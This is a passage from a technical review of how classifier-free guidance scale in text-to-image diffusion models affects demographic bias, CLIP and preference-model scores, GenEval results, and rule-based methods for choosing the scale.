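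With ten digits and ten colours, however, guidance at w = 13 strengthened the link between digit and colour for six digits and weakened it for the other four. Grey backgrounds disappeared completely. The odds formula predicts the opposite, because grey is the background of 90% of the nines in the training data but only about 10% of all the images. Roos and colleagues explain that guidance pushes colours away from the average colour, which is close to grey, and towards the extremes.

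The experiment may have exaggerated the effect, because it used a fixed average of the predictions for the ten digits as the unconditional prediction. A proper unconditional prediction would give more weight to the digits that fit the noisy image so far, so it would move towards grey once the image looked like a grey nine. Still, the experiment is a warning that the odds formula can get even the direction wrong.

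Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in which the share of red images rose evenly across the digits from 20% to 80%. Without guidance, the generated shares were within 2 percentage points of those in the training data. Guidance moved the shares further apart, and about two thirds of the movement occurred between the two lowest scales. Guidance should have left a share of 50% unchanged, because that was the share of red in the whole dataset, but in the curve fitted to the results the unchanged share was 45%.

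They also steered a single diffusion model with two separately trained classifiers whose training data had opposite biases. The shares moved in opposite directions. Since the diffusion model's own majority was the same both times, this is good evidence that the direction depends on the guidance signal.

### Gender in text-to-image models

In *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 images of doctors, CEOs, nurses and teachers at each of five guidance scales. The share of the more common gender and the CLIP score both rose with the scale. They show the results only as a plot, so the size of the change is hard to state.

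The 2026 paper, which shares one author with this one, covers Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and a version of FLUX.2, a more recent model from Black Forest Labs. At each of five guidance scales, Kim and colleagues generated 300 images for each combination of occupation and prompt wording and had a CLIP model label each image as male or female. They then compared the results at the lowest and highest scales for 25 occupations that have US workforce statistics, using four wordings for each.

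| Result | Stable Diffusion 3, w = 1.5 to 7.5 | FLUX.2, w = 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male occupations: cases where the share of men rose | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| Average rise in those cases | 8.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Mostly female occupations: cases where the share of women rose | 70.8% | 39.6% |
| Average rise in those cases | 5.2 points | 13.1 points |
| Share of women at which the direction changes | 61% | 63% |

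On FLUX.2, an occupation with 55% women at the lowest guidance scale tended to have a smaller share of women at the highest, so guidance did not always favour the majority. The odds formula also gives a decrease if 63% of the people in the model's unconditional images are women. The share would then fall from 55% at w = 1 to about 24% at w = 5.

Kim and colleagues inferred the 63% from the fitted curve, but they also tested the explanation by moving the input for the unconditional estimate towards "male" while leaving the prompt and the network unchanged. The point where the direction changed then moved from 61% to 52% for Stable Diffusion 3 and from 63% to 50% for FLUX.2. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than a correlation would be, because this change alters only the term that guidance pushes away from. The result also means that a model whose unconditional images lean towards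 women can produce more men when a user raises the guidance scale.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave a noisier result, with the direction changing somewhere below 50%. The sweep started at a scale of 2.5, so it probably missed most of the change. In the experiment with coloured digits, the shares moved most at the lowest scales. The odds formula shows the same pattern, with a 70% share reaching 93% by w = 3 and having little room to rise further. Lowering the scale from 7.5 to 5 may therefore do little to reduce a model's skew.

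A model's images can also concentrate on the opposite of the stereotype. In the 2024 paper, Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated about 30 women among 1,000 CEOs, while Stable Diffusion 3 generated almost only women. Neither model reproduced the mixture among US chief executives, about two thirds of whom are men.

### Models that developers have already balanced

Kim and colleagues (2026) also tested two methods that alter Stable Diffusion 1.5 to produce more equal numbers of men and women at w = 7.5. The balance didn't carry over well to other scales. For a given occupation, the gap between the highest and lowest share of women across the five scales averaged 13.2 percentage points with one method and 19.3 with the other. A developer who changes the scale of such a model has to check the balance again.

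Their own correction, StayFair, shifts the unconditional input by an amount suited to each prompt. For unaltered FLUX.2, it reduced the average gap from 15.9 to 8.4 points. Some of the remaining gap may be due to chance. If the true share were 90% at every scale and each measurement used 100 independent images, the highest and lowest of five measurements would still differ by about 7 points on average. Using the same starting noise at each scale would lower that figure.

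### Race, geography and a case near parity

With more than two groups, knowing which group is largest helps even less in predicting which groups' shares will grow with the guidance scale. Kim and colleagues (2026) sorted the people in Stable Diffusion 3 images into four racial groups. As the guidance scale rose, the largest group gained share from a smaller one for "author", but the reverse happened for "singer" and "scientist". For "photographer", two groups gained share.

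Guidance can also strengthen an attribute that an edit should leave unchanged. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) tested edits meant to change only a person's sex. Raising the scale from 1.0 to 2.5 also made race easier for a classifier to recognise and raised its AUC from 75.6 to 90.5. (AUC measures how well a classifier separates two groups, and 50 is chance level.) The AUC reflects how clearly race appears in the images but doesn't measure how many people of each race the model draws.

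Astolfi and colleagues compared the six world regions in the GeoDE photographs, varying only the guidance scale within each model. Africa and West Asia had the worst combinations of realism and variety, and the differences between regions grew as realism rose and variety fell. They suggest that maximising realism might strengthen stereotypes, but they measured variety, which can fall without any stereotype. The best settings also came from several models, so the growing differences aren't due to guidance alone.

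Rahman and colleagues tested three prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. CLIP's average probability that the person was male was high for a lawyer and low for a librarian at all the scales they tested. For a lead scientist it stayed near one half, so they found little sign of a skew. This may not mean equal numbers of men and women, because the prompt asked for a lab coat and goggles. If these hide the person's features, CLIP could give many images a probability near one half whether they show a man or a woman.

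### Does CLIP score favour stereotypes?

Choosing the scale by CLIP score favours a high scale, and therefore any concentration on stereotypes that guidance causes. It could also favour stereotypes directly if CLIP gives a higher score to an image that fits the stereotype, such as a male CEO for "a photo of a CEO", than to an equally good image that doesn't.

Even a small preference for stereotypical images could matter. Suppose they score 0.01 higher in cosine similarity. If guidance raises their share from 70% to 93%, the average CLIP score rises by 0.0023, although no image matches its prompt any better. When Backour and colleagues swept the guidance scale of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the total gain in CLIP score between w = 4.5 and w = 11.5 was 0.0025.

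There are reasons to suspect that CLIP score is higher for stereotypical pictures. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) cites earlier findings that CLIP has gender and racial biases and gives more weight to women's physical features, such as hair. But a bias in CLIP's vectors doesn't mean that its score ranks stereotypical pictures higher. The 2024 experiment with four professions doesn't settle the question either, because raising the guidance scale improves the match to the prompt and changes the shares at the same time.

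StayFair comes closer to a test because it changes the gender shares while keeping the guidance scales the same. On FLUX.2, it brought the share of women 6.7 percentage points closer to 50% on average, and CLIP score went from 28.18 to 28.17. If images of the more common gender scored one point higher, which corresponds to 0.01 in cosine similarity, CLIP score should have fallen by about 0.07. The standard deviation between repeats was about 0.02, so a preference that large seems unlikely for these occupations as a whole, though it could still exist for some of them.

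Fair Diffusion and weak guidance, by contrast, reduced gender imbalance but lowered CLIP score. Both methods assign a gender to each image and steer towards it. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, they reduced the largest deviation from parity across the five scales from 32.5 points to 10.8 and 12.0 respectively. Their CLIP scores were 27.33 and 27.38, compared with 27.61 for ordinary guidance. This could mean that CLIP favours stereotypical images, but the extra steering could also weaken the match to the rest of the prompt. In the 2024 paper, CADS, which adds noise to the prompt, made gender and race more varied, but CLIP score also fell and some images no longer matched the prompt.

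To test the scorer directly, a developer can generate pairs of images for "a photo of a female CEO" and "a photo of a male CEO" from the same starting noise, discard pairs in which either image is defective or doesn't look like a CEO, and score the remaining images against "a photo of a CEO". The average score difference within pairs estimates the preference. Repeating the test for nurses and other mostly female occupations helps distinguish a preference for stereotypes from a general preference for images of men.

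### A test to run at each scale

A useful test needs neutral prompts like those people use, some about people and some about places or things, such as "a religious place", "a house" or "a wedding". Each prompt should have several wordings, because Kim and colleagues (2026) found that four neutral wordings for the same occupation produced sharply different shares of women. Twenty prompts with 100 images each at four scales make 8,000 images. The scales could be 1, 2, 3 and the published one. If the unguided images at scale 1 are too poor to label, 1.5 could replace it.

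The developer should keep the sampler and the number of steps fixed, as in any guidance sweep. Roos and colleagues generated portraits of a lawyer with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and found that, at the same guidance scale, the share of the more common gender ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of steps. The less common gender therefore ranged from about 1 in 20 images to 1 in 77, which is a large relative difference.

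For one prompt at one scale, the standard error of the share is √(share × (1 − share)/n). With 100 images and a share of 70%, it is 4.6 points, so a change of 5 points means little. Reusing the starting noise makes the comparison between two scales more precise. If b images gain the attribute when the scale rises and c images lose it, then

standard error of the change = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

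With b = 15, c = 5 and n = 100, the share rises by 10 points, with a standard error of 4.4 points. If the shares of 70% and 80% came from two independent sets of 100, the difference would have a standard error of 6.1 points.

Labels need a check of their own. A program can label thousands of images, but people should label a few hundred of the same images at each scale, because blurred or malformed faces at low scales may cause more errors. Suppose the program recognises 95% of the men and mistakes 10% of the women for men. A true rise in the share of men from 70% to 95% will then appear as a rise from 69.5% to 90.8%. The correction is

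true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

where the detection rate is the 95% and the false positive rate the 10%. If CLIP supplies the labels, this check also guards against CLIP's own stereotypes, such as labelling a person with short hair and a tool belt as a man. Labels based on appearance can't identify anyone's actual gender or race, and they leave out people who don't fit the categories.

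The developer should report how many images had no usable label at each scale. Kim and colleagues (2026) discarded images when CLIP's confidence in the gender was below 0.7. If more images are unclear at low scales, each gender's share of the remaining images can change with the scale even when the model draws the same mixture of people.

To judge all the scales together, Rahman and colleagues take the largest gap between the measured share and a chosen target, then put a margin around it:

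margin = √(ln(2K/α) / (2n))

Here K is the number of scales, n the number of images at each scale, and α the accepted chance of error. With four scales and α = 0.05, the margin is 16 points for 100 images and 5 points for 1,000. The model passes if the whole interval is within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. With 100 images per scale, a model can fail only if its skew is very large, so this rule suits a final check on a few important prompts better than a first look at many.

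Rahman and colleagues saved time by training a small network to predict how the CLIP label develops during sampling, and they judged each prompt from its predictions. With a tolerance of 10 points, the lawyer and librarian prompts failed and the scientist prompt was inconclusive. The network was about 19 times faster per sample than generating an image, but its training and test data required 6,000 sampling runs per prompt. For a single sweep, counting generated images is simpler.

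### What to compare the share with

Whether a share of 85% men is too high or too low depends on the target, and researchers disagree about which target to use. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), define bias as the deviation from an even split between men and women. Kim and colleagues (2026) also measure the distance from 50%, though they accept that the training data could be the target instead. An even split is easy to apply and needs no outside statistics, but by that standard a realistic portrayal of a profession counts as biased if the profession has unequal numbers of men and women.

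Bianchi and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's output with real-world statistics. This comparison shows whether the images exaggerate real-world patterns, but the developer has to choose which country's statistics to use and from which year. Roos and colleagues object that it can't show whether a model has amplified patterns in its training data or merely copied them, and argue that a claim of amplification requires comparing the output with the training data.

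That baseline is hard to obtain. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 haven't published their training data. Even when the data is public, the comparison is difficult because, as Seshadri and colleagues found, training captions are more detailed than the short, neutral prompts in audits. Accounting for this difference removed much, but not all, of the apparent amplification.

The choice of baseline can change the verdict. Rahman and colleagues put the largest gap from parity for the librarian prompt at 40.5 to 50.6 points, which corresponds to at most about 10% men. About 15% of US librarians are men. Measured from that share, the gap would be roughly 6 to 15 points, and with the same 10-point tolerance the result would be inconclusive instead of a failure.

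For choosing a guidance scale, the most useful comparison is with the same model's unguided images. Kim and colleagues (2026) split the total deviation accordingly:

share at w − target = (share at w − share at w = 1) + (share at w = 1 − target)

The first bracket is the part due to guidance and doesn't depend on the target. If a model draws 60% men without guidance and 85% at w = 5, guidance has added 25 percentage points, whatever the target share is. No choice of scale can remove the second bracket on its own, although guidance may happen to offset it.

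Whether the added percentage points are a fault still depends on the target. About 87% of US nurses are women. If a model drew 75% women for "nurse" without guidance and 87% at w = 3, a developer aiming for parity would prefer no guidance, while one aiming to match the workforce would prefer w = 3.

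## Choosing by human preference models and question-based tests

Choosing the guidance scale by CLIP score gives saturated, uniform images, and choosing it by FID gives images that people like less. Researchers have built human preference models to predict people's choices directly. If these models' predictions held at every scale, a developer could run a sweep, score the images and take the scale with the highest average, without collecting human ratings. The best-known models, HPS v2, PickScore and ImageReward, predict people's choices better than CLIP score does. But HPS v2 and ImageReward tend to give higher scores as the guidance scale rises, even far beyond the scales that developers publish.

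### How preference models learn from choices

To build HPS v2, Wu, Hao and colleagues hired 57 people to compare and check images, then trained a CLIP model further on their choices (*Human Preference Score v2*, 2023). PickScore also starts from CLIP, but its choices come from a web application where people typed their own prompts and picked the better of two images (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, *Pick-a-Pic*, 2023). Xu, Liu and colleagues started ImageReward from BLIP, another network for images and text, because BLIP predicted choices slightly better than CLIP in their tests (*ImageReward*, 2023).

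| | HPS v2 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | CLIP ViT-H/14 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | BLIP |
| Choices | 798,000 | 584,000 | 137,000 |
| Who chose | Hired annotators | Users of a web application | Hired annotators |

Training works the same way for all three. The network scores two images of the same prompt, and training adjusts it until the difference between the scores predicts which image people chose:

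predicted share choosing image 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two images' scores. If the scores are equal, each image has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring image's chance to 73%. In HPS v2 and PickScore, the score is still the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt, but training has changed the vectors so that the similarity also reflects how attractive the image is. Wu and colleagues told annotators to rank an attractive image above one that matched the prompt better but was badly distorted or blurred.

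### Why they looked better than CLIP score

Wu and colleagues tested how often each scorer picked the image that people had preferred, using their own test set and ImageReward's.

| Scorer | HPS v2 test set | ImageReward test set |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 65.1% | 57.1% |
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 65.1% |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 62.9% |
| HPS v2 | 83.3% | 65.7% |
| One person predicting another | 78.1% | 65.3% |

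Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. HPS v2 had an advantage on its own test set because Wu and colleagues tuned its training settings to do well there. But all three preference models were more accurate than CLIP on both that set and the ImageReward set, where the best of them were about as accurate as a person.

Most of these comparisons were between different generators, but Kirstain and colleagues also compared guidance scales. They ran three versions of Stable Diffusion at scales of 3, 6 and 9, which gave nine settings, and had friends and colleagues rank the images for 100 COCO captions. The settings' win rates according to PickScore correlated at 0.917 with their win rates according to people. For FID, the correlation was −0.900, so people mostly liked the settings with better FID less. Users of the web application likewise usually preferred images from an early version of Stable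 Diffusion XL at a scale of 9 to its images at 3.

PickScore seems a much better guide than FID for guidance scales up to 9. Sweeps often go higher, where the evidence is less encouraging.

### Scores that keep rising with the scale

*Guidance Matters* reports how several scores change as the guidance scale of Stable Diffusion XL rises from 5.5 to 20. For one prompt, "An astronaut riding a horse," the HPS v2 score rises from 31.45 at a scale of 5.5 to 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20, although the researchers judge that the image gets worse.

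An HPS v2 score is a cosine similarity multiplied by 100. During training, CLIP models divide the cosine by a temperature, which usually ends at about 0.01. If that holds for HPS v2, one point equals one unit in the formula above, and the model predicts that 76% of people would choose the astronaut image at scale 20 over the one at 5.5. Most of the gain comes between 5.5 and 10. The predicted share is 69% for 10 over 5.5, 58% for 15 over 10, and 51% for 20 over 15. For this prompt, the HPS v2 score does not fall even at the extreme scale of 20.

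Across the Pick-a-Pic prompts, most of the scores rose over the whole range of guidance scales. The exceptions were PickScore and the aesthetic predictor, a network that rates an image's attractiveness without using the prompt.

The rise may depend on the generator. *Guidance Matters* also lists average HPS v2 scores for ordinary guidance at several other scales. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the DrawBench prompts, the average was 27.09 at a scale of 5.5, 27.80 at 9.1 and 26.96 at 11.7, so it peaked between 5.5 and 11.7. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 it rose only from 29.23 at 4.5 to 29.50 at 9.3. The runs may have used different samplers, so these figures aren't a proper sweep, but they suggest that a developer can't assume the same curve for every model.

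### The effective guidance scale

The purpose of *Guidance Matters* was to find out whether new guidance methods improve images or merely raise the scale under another name. To do this, the researchers calculate an effective guidance scale for each method. At each step, they take the difference between the method's guided noise estimate and the unconditional estimate, and measure how far it extends in the direction that ordinary guidance would use:

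effective scale = (g · d) / (d · d)

Here g is the guided estimate minus the unconditional one, and d is the conditional estimate minus the unconditional one. In ordinary guidance, g = w × d, and the effective scale is w. If d is (0.10, 0) and another method produces g = (0.80, 0.30), the effective scale is (g · d)/(d · d) = 0.08/0.01 = 8. The remaining part of g, (0, 0.30), is at right angles to d, so no ordinary guidance scale could produce it.

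The researchers average this value over all the steps and rerun ordinary guidance at that average, a procedure they call guidance-aware evaluation. A method that beats ordinary guidance at a scale of 5.5 but loses to it at the matched scale probably won because its guidance was stronger. The match is approximate because the average hides changes in strength between steps, such as strong guidance early and weak guidance later.

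They tested eight methods on Stable Diffusion XL. Three of them, SAG, PAG and SEG, disturb the network's attention layers to get a weaker prediction and then steer away from it. FreeU amplifies some of the network's internal features, Z-Sampling repeatedly steps back towards noise and denoises again, and CFG++ reformulates the guidance step. Adaptive projected guidance (APG) corrects oversaturation. The researchers designed the last method, TDG, to show how easily a method can exploit the scores. It blanks half the words of the prompt at random to get a weaker prediction, and they tuned its settings to win on HPS v2.

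The table shows the share of prompts on which each method scored higher than ordinary guidance, averaged over HPS v2, ImageReward, PickScore, CLIP score and the aesthetic predictor. HPD is the HPS v2 prompt set.

| Method | Effective scale (Pick-a-Pic) | Pick-a-Pic: against w = 5.5 | Pick-a-Pic: against matched scale | HPD: against w = 5.5 | HPD: against matched scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 13.5 | 73% | 69% | 70% | 62% |
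| CFG++ | 8.9 | 61% | 58% | 61% | 53% |
| SAG | 8.1 | 60% | 52% | 60% | 53% |
| TDG | 8.3 | 57% | 48% | 56% | 48% |
| SEG | 6.1 | 52% | 47% | 52% | 49% |
| PAG | 6.0 | 52% | 45% | 53% | 51% |
| FreeU | 7.5 | 46% | 40% | 47% | 42% |
| APG | 15.1 | 41% | 38% | 41% | 41% |

The Pick-a-Pic results come from only 100 prompts, so a single score's win rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With HPD's 3,200 prompts, the standard error is below 1 point. On HPD, only Z-Sampling keeps a clear lead at the matched scale. As the researchers intended, TDG wins 67% of comparisons against ordinary guidance when judged by HPS v2 alone, but 47% once the scales match.

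### The low score for adaptive projected guidance

HPS v2 scored APG above ordinary guidance at a scale of 5.5 on only 20% of the Pick-a-Pic prompts. *Guidance Matters* attributes this to APG's lower saturation, which the scores do not reward. The aesthetic predictor rated the two methods about equally.

Another possible explanation is that APG's images are too pale at the nominal scale of 15 that the researchers used. If so, the lower HPS v2 scores are justified.

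The paper's average scores also conflict with its win rates. APG's average HPS v2 score was 28.70, higher than the 28.51 for ordinary guidance, which could happen if APG lost narrowly on most prompts and won by a wide margin on a few. But the table gives identical averages for Pick-a-Pic and HPD, two different prompt sets, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

### PickScore is less affected

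*Guidance Matters* lists PickScore as an exception to the rise in its sweep, but later groups it with HPS v2 and ImageReward as "largely affected by large guidance scales". The win rates help resolve this, because if a score favours higher scales, ordinary guidance becomes harder to beat at the matched scale and the other methods' win rates fall. These are the average falls over the eight methods on HPD.

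| Score | Average fall in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 11.5 |
| ImageReward | 7.0 |
| CLIP score | 4.8 |
| PickScore | 4.5 |
| Aesthetic predictor | −3.1 |

PickScore favours the matched scales over a scale of 5.5, but less than half as strongly as HPS v2. Both this result and the sweep are consistent with a score that rises up to a moderate scale and then falls.

The training data may explain part of the difference. Kirstain and colleagues varied the guidance scale in their application, so PickScore could learn from choices between images made by the same model at two scales. In the HPS v2 data, the images in a pair come from different sources, and Wu and colleagues generated all their Stable Diffusion images at 7.5, so the data included none at 15 or 20. The training data can't explain all of the difference, because ImageReward's score also rose, even though its training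 images came from a collection of images that users had generated, presumably at many scales.

### Do people like vivid colour?

*Guidance Matters* attributes the rise to people's liking for vivid colours, which it says preference models have learned. To test whether the models had learned this, the researchers changed the saturation of 20 COCO photographs. HPS v2 rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them, and so did ImageReward. Because only the colour changed, this is good evidence that both scores respond to saturation itself. It doesn't show that they keep rising once the colours look unnatural, because a preference for normal colour over faded colour could produce the same correlation.

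The evidence about people has a similar gap. The paper cites *The effects of color and saturation on the enjoyment of real-life images* (Lin, Mottaghi and Shams, 2023), but none of the experiments in that study raised saturation above the original, so they can't show that people like oversaturated images. In each experiment, 33 students rated 400 pictures for pleasantness, from −100 to 100. Pleasant pictures averaged 33 in colour and 23 in greyscale. Unpleasant ones averaged −43 in colour and −41 in greyscale, so colour made them slightly worse. A third experiment compared the originals with versions at half the saturation.

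Other research suggests that people like stronger colour only up to a point. According to *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images*, people prefer photographs slightly more colourful than the originals, and Western adults prefer saturated colours as long as they aren't too vivid. In *Contextual decoupling in color preference*, people rated the most intense workspace colours lower than several moderate ones. A preference model trained mostly on moderately colourful images could have learned that people prefer more colour without learning that they dislike too much of it.

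### Misreading people or reporting them correctly

A preference model that favours a high scale may be right. People chose images made at 9 over those made at 3 in the Pick-a-Pic application, in GLIDE's vote they chose 3.0 over the scale with the best FID, and for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium they chose 4.14 over 1.6. Over those ranges, a score that rises with the scale matches people's preferences. The falling win rates in guidance-aware evaluation don't prove that preference models are biased, since the rates would also fall if ordinary guidance really made better images at 9 than at 5.5.

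The charge of bias therefore depends on scales such as 15 and 20, where *Guidance Matters* claims that the images degrade. The paper used no human raters and bases this claim on the researchers' own judgement and example pictures. Many people would probably agree, but the size of the error is unknown.

Even sincere choices can mislead a preference model. Raising the scale improves the match to the prompt but also strengthens colour. If someone picks the higher-scale image because it contains the right objects, the label doesn't record that reason, and the model can learn to reward the colour. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows pairs from Pick-a-Pic in which the preferred image has unnatural colours. Someone choosing between two flawed images may not like the colours of the one they pick.

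A developer could test a preference model on one image generator by showing people pairs of images made at guidance scales of 7.5 and 15, then comparing their choices with the model's predictions. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of the share choosing the higher scale is about 2.5 percentage points. If HPS v2 predicts that 60% will choose the higher scale and only 40% do, it overestimates the preference for that scale.

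### HPSv3 and other newer models

In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a language model that can process images. They trained it on 1.17 million comparisons covering 16 generators, and had 9 to 19 people judge each pair in most of the dataset. They also added nearly 58,000 high-quality photographs so the model could compare generated images with real ones. These photographs could teach it what natural colour looks like.

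High guidance scales inflate HPSv3 scores somewhat less than HPS v2 scores. On the 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts, moving to the matched scale lowered the eight methods' win rates by an average of 6.4 points under HPSv3 and 10.9 under HPS v2. APG's win rate was 44% under HPSv3 and 20% under HPS v2. With ordinary guidance, the average HPSv3 score rose from 6.84 at a scale of 5.5 to 7.66 at 7.5, and was still 7.62 at 15.1. If the different runs are comparable, the score levels off early, so a developer couldn't use it to choose between 7.5 and 15. UnifiedReward, another recent scorer, also rated APG below ordinary guidance.

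A more direct remedy is to change the training images. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a preference model trained on about 5 million votes, with the brightness, contrast and saturation of each image varied at random. Since the votes stay the same, the model learns that these properties are poor predictors of what people chose. This should reduce its bias toward vivid images, but it could also stop the model from penalising garish ones, so a separate colour check would still be necessary.

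*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) argues that scores based on text-image match penalize good images for containing details the prompt doesn't mention. Its preference model avoids this penalty by using only the image, but it therefore can't detect when a higher guidance scale adds a missing object that the prompt asked for.

Preference models also have biases. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) scored pictures of faces against the text "a photo of a face". Of the attributes tested, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with scores from PickScore, HPSv3 and two other preference models, but not with those from CLIP, so preference training seems to have introduced the bias. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), researchers optimised images directly for HPS or ImageReward, and the people shown, who were of various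 backgrounds, increasingly became White. Choosing among a dozen guidance scales selects for such biases far less strongly than direct optimisation does, but replacing CLIP score with a preference model does not protect against stereotypes.

### GenEval and VQAScore

Other tests check whether the image contains what the prompt requested, not how attractive it is. GenEval uses 553 simple prompts, some of which request a given number of objects. A detector finds and counts the objects in the image and checks their positions, and a CLIP model classifies their colours. The overall score is the average over six categories.

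*Guidance Matters* gives GenEval results for ordinary guidance on Stable Diffusion XL at nine scales, including these five.

| Guidance scale w | Two objects | Counting | Colours | Position | Colour of each object | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 75.6% | 37.7% | 85.1% | 10.9% | 26.9% | 55.8% |
| 7.6 | 76.8% | 48.8% | 88.3% | 12.0% | 25.0% | 58.5% |
| 8.8 | 76.8% | 48.8% | 87.2% | 12.0% | 24.0% | 58.1% |
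| 14.1 | 78.8% | 46.3% | 89.4% | 12.0% | 31.0% | 59.6% |
| 16.1 | 77.8% | 36.3% | 85.1% | 16.0% | 25.0% | 56.5% |

The sixth category, a single object, scored at or near 100% at every guidance scale tested. The overall score is highest at a scale of 14.1 and lower at 16.1. With about 100 prompts per category and apparently one image for each, the standard error of an overall score is about 1.6 points. The improvement between scales 5.5 and 14.1 is therefore probably real, but the differences among the scores at 7.6, 8.8 and 14.1 could easily be due to chance.

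The paper's description of this rise as another case of bias towards large scales seems too harsh. Guidance is meant to make images match their prompts, and most of the gain between 5.5 and 8.8 comes from counting, which has little to do with vivid colour. If the detector finds three clocks where it used to find two, the image most likely does contain three. Some of the gain could still be an artefact, because strong guidance tends to produce isolated objects that a detector recognises easily, and a saturated red is easier to name than a dull one. To check, people could answer the same questions about a few hundred images from each scale.

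GenEval, like CLIP score, does not measure colour quality or variety. A developer who chose the scale with the highest score would pick 14.1, even if every check were correct. It is better to find the scale above which the score no longer clearly improves, here about 7.6, and treat higher scales as unnecessary for prompts of this kind.

VQAScore works with any prompt. The score is the probability that a visual question-answering model gives to "yes" when asked whether an image shows what the prompt describes. Such a model can distinguish which object is red and which is blue, a difference CLIP score may miss. *Guidance Matters* doesn't include VQAScore, so its results don't show how VQAScore changes with guidance scale. Because the score can't exceed 1, it should level off once most images match their prompts. The question doesn't cover whether the colours are natural or whether the images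 differ from each other.

Related tests seem to level off. In Astolfi and colleagues' question-based test, the largest gain came below a scale of 3. On OneIG-Bench, which uses its own prompts, the alignment score for Stable Diffusion XL rose from 0.564 at a scale of 5.5 to 0.594 at 8, and was still 0.594 at 10. The diversity score fell from 0.440 at 5.5 to 0.404 at 10. By raising the scale from 8 to 10, the developer would lose diversity without any measured gain in alignment.

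### Asking people directly

Having people vote on images from the developer's own model avoids relying on a preference model that may never have seen similar images. People can also object to garish colours, six fingers or the absence of a dog that the prompt asked for, even if no one planned a test for them.

Building a preference dataset takes a lot of work. Xu and colleagues needed two months of annotation for ImageReward, and Wu and colleagues tested each candidate annotator on 300 groups of images. Choosing among four scales takes much less. Comparing each of the six pairs of scales 400 times requires 2,400 votes. At 20 seconds per vote, that is about 13 hours, which costs roughly 270 yuan (under $40) at the 20 yuan an hour that Wu and colleagues list for annotators. Wages elsewhere may be ten times higher, and recruiting and checking the raters adds to the cost, but the total is still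 small compared with the cost of training a model.

The votes will be noisy. Two people agreed on 78% of pairs in the HPS v2 test set, but on only 65% when the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, which are similar in quality. Images from two neighbouring guidance scales of one model may be even harder to tell apart. Raters also don't know what the author of a prompt had in mind. When Kirstain and colleagues asked outsiders to predict the users' choices, the outsiders scored 68.0%, while random answers scored 56.8% because of how the test counted ties.

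Raters who compare one pair of images at a time can't detect repetition across samples, and neither can a preference model. Raters therefore also need to see a grid of images for each scale and answer a separate question about variety. Even a grid of 16 images is too small to estimate the share of men or women accurately, so that still requires counting them in a larger sample.

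## Setting the scale by a rule, or varying it by noise level and prompt

Developers have to repeat a vote for every new model, and the vote can only compare the scales included in it. Backour and colleagues derived a formula for calculating a scale from a few hundred photographs without generating any images. Other researchers vary the scale w during sampling or from one prompt to the next, and some train guidance into the model.

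### Variance-matched guidance

The formula builds on Backour and colleagues' argument that guidance restores variance missing from the network's predictions. Their rule, variance-matched guidance, sets w so that the guided predictions have the same variance as real images.

Let V₀ be the variance of the unconditional predictions, V₁ that of the conditional ones, C the covariance between the two, and V the variance of real images. The guided prediction is unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional), so its variance is

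V₀ + 2w(C − V₀) + w²(V₀ + V₁ − 2C)

Setting this equal to V gives a quadratic equation:

aw² − 2bw + c = 0, with a = V₀ + V₁ − 2C, b = V₀ − C and c = V₀ − V

w = (b ± √(b² − ac)) / a

Suppose V₀ = 0.80, V₁ = 0.84, V = 1 and C = 0.81. Then a = 0.02, b = −0.01 and c = −0.20, and the solutions are w = 2.70 and w = −3.70. Classifier-free guidance uses the positive solution, which is sensitive to small differences between the two predictions. It would be 2.24 with C = 0.80 and 3.22 with C = 0.815.

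To measure these quantities, a program adds noise to captioned photographs at each of the sampler's noise levels and runs the network on them with and without the captions. Solving the equation separately at each level gives a schedule of scales, while averaging a, b and c over the levels before solving gives one constant scale.

For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the calculation took about 460,000 passes through the network, compared with 34 million for the 42-scale sweep. It could have taken far fewer, because the standard deviation of the resulting scale is only 0.06 with 256 photographs instead of the 5,705 that Backour and colleagues used.

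### Agreement with published scales

Backour and colleagues calculated the constant for eleven models that generate images, video, sound or human motion.

| Model | Output | Calculated scale | Published scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Images | 7.44 | 7.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Images | 4.14 | 4.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Images | 2.88 | 3.5 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | Images | 4.74 | 4.0 |
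| Stable Video Diffusion | Video | 1.50 | 2.0 (average) |
| Wan2.1 | Video | 4.40 | 5.0 |
| CogVideoX-2B | Video | 6.22 | 6.0 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | Video for robotics | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| AudioLDM 2 | Sound | 4.11 | 3.5 |
| Stable Audio Open | Sound | 7.88 | 7.0 |
| MDM | Motion | 2.23 | 2.5 |

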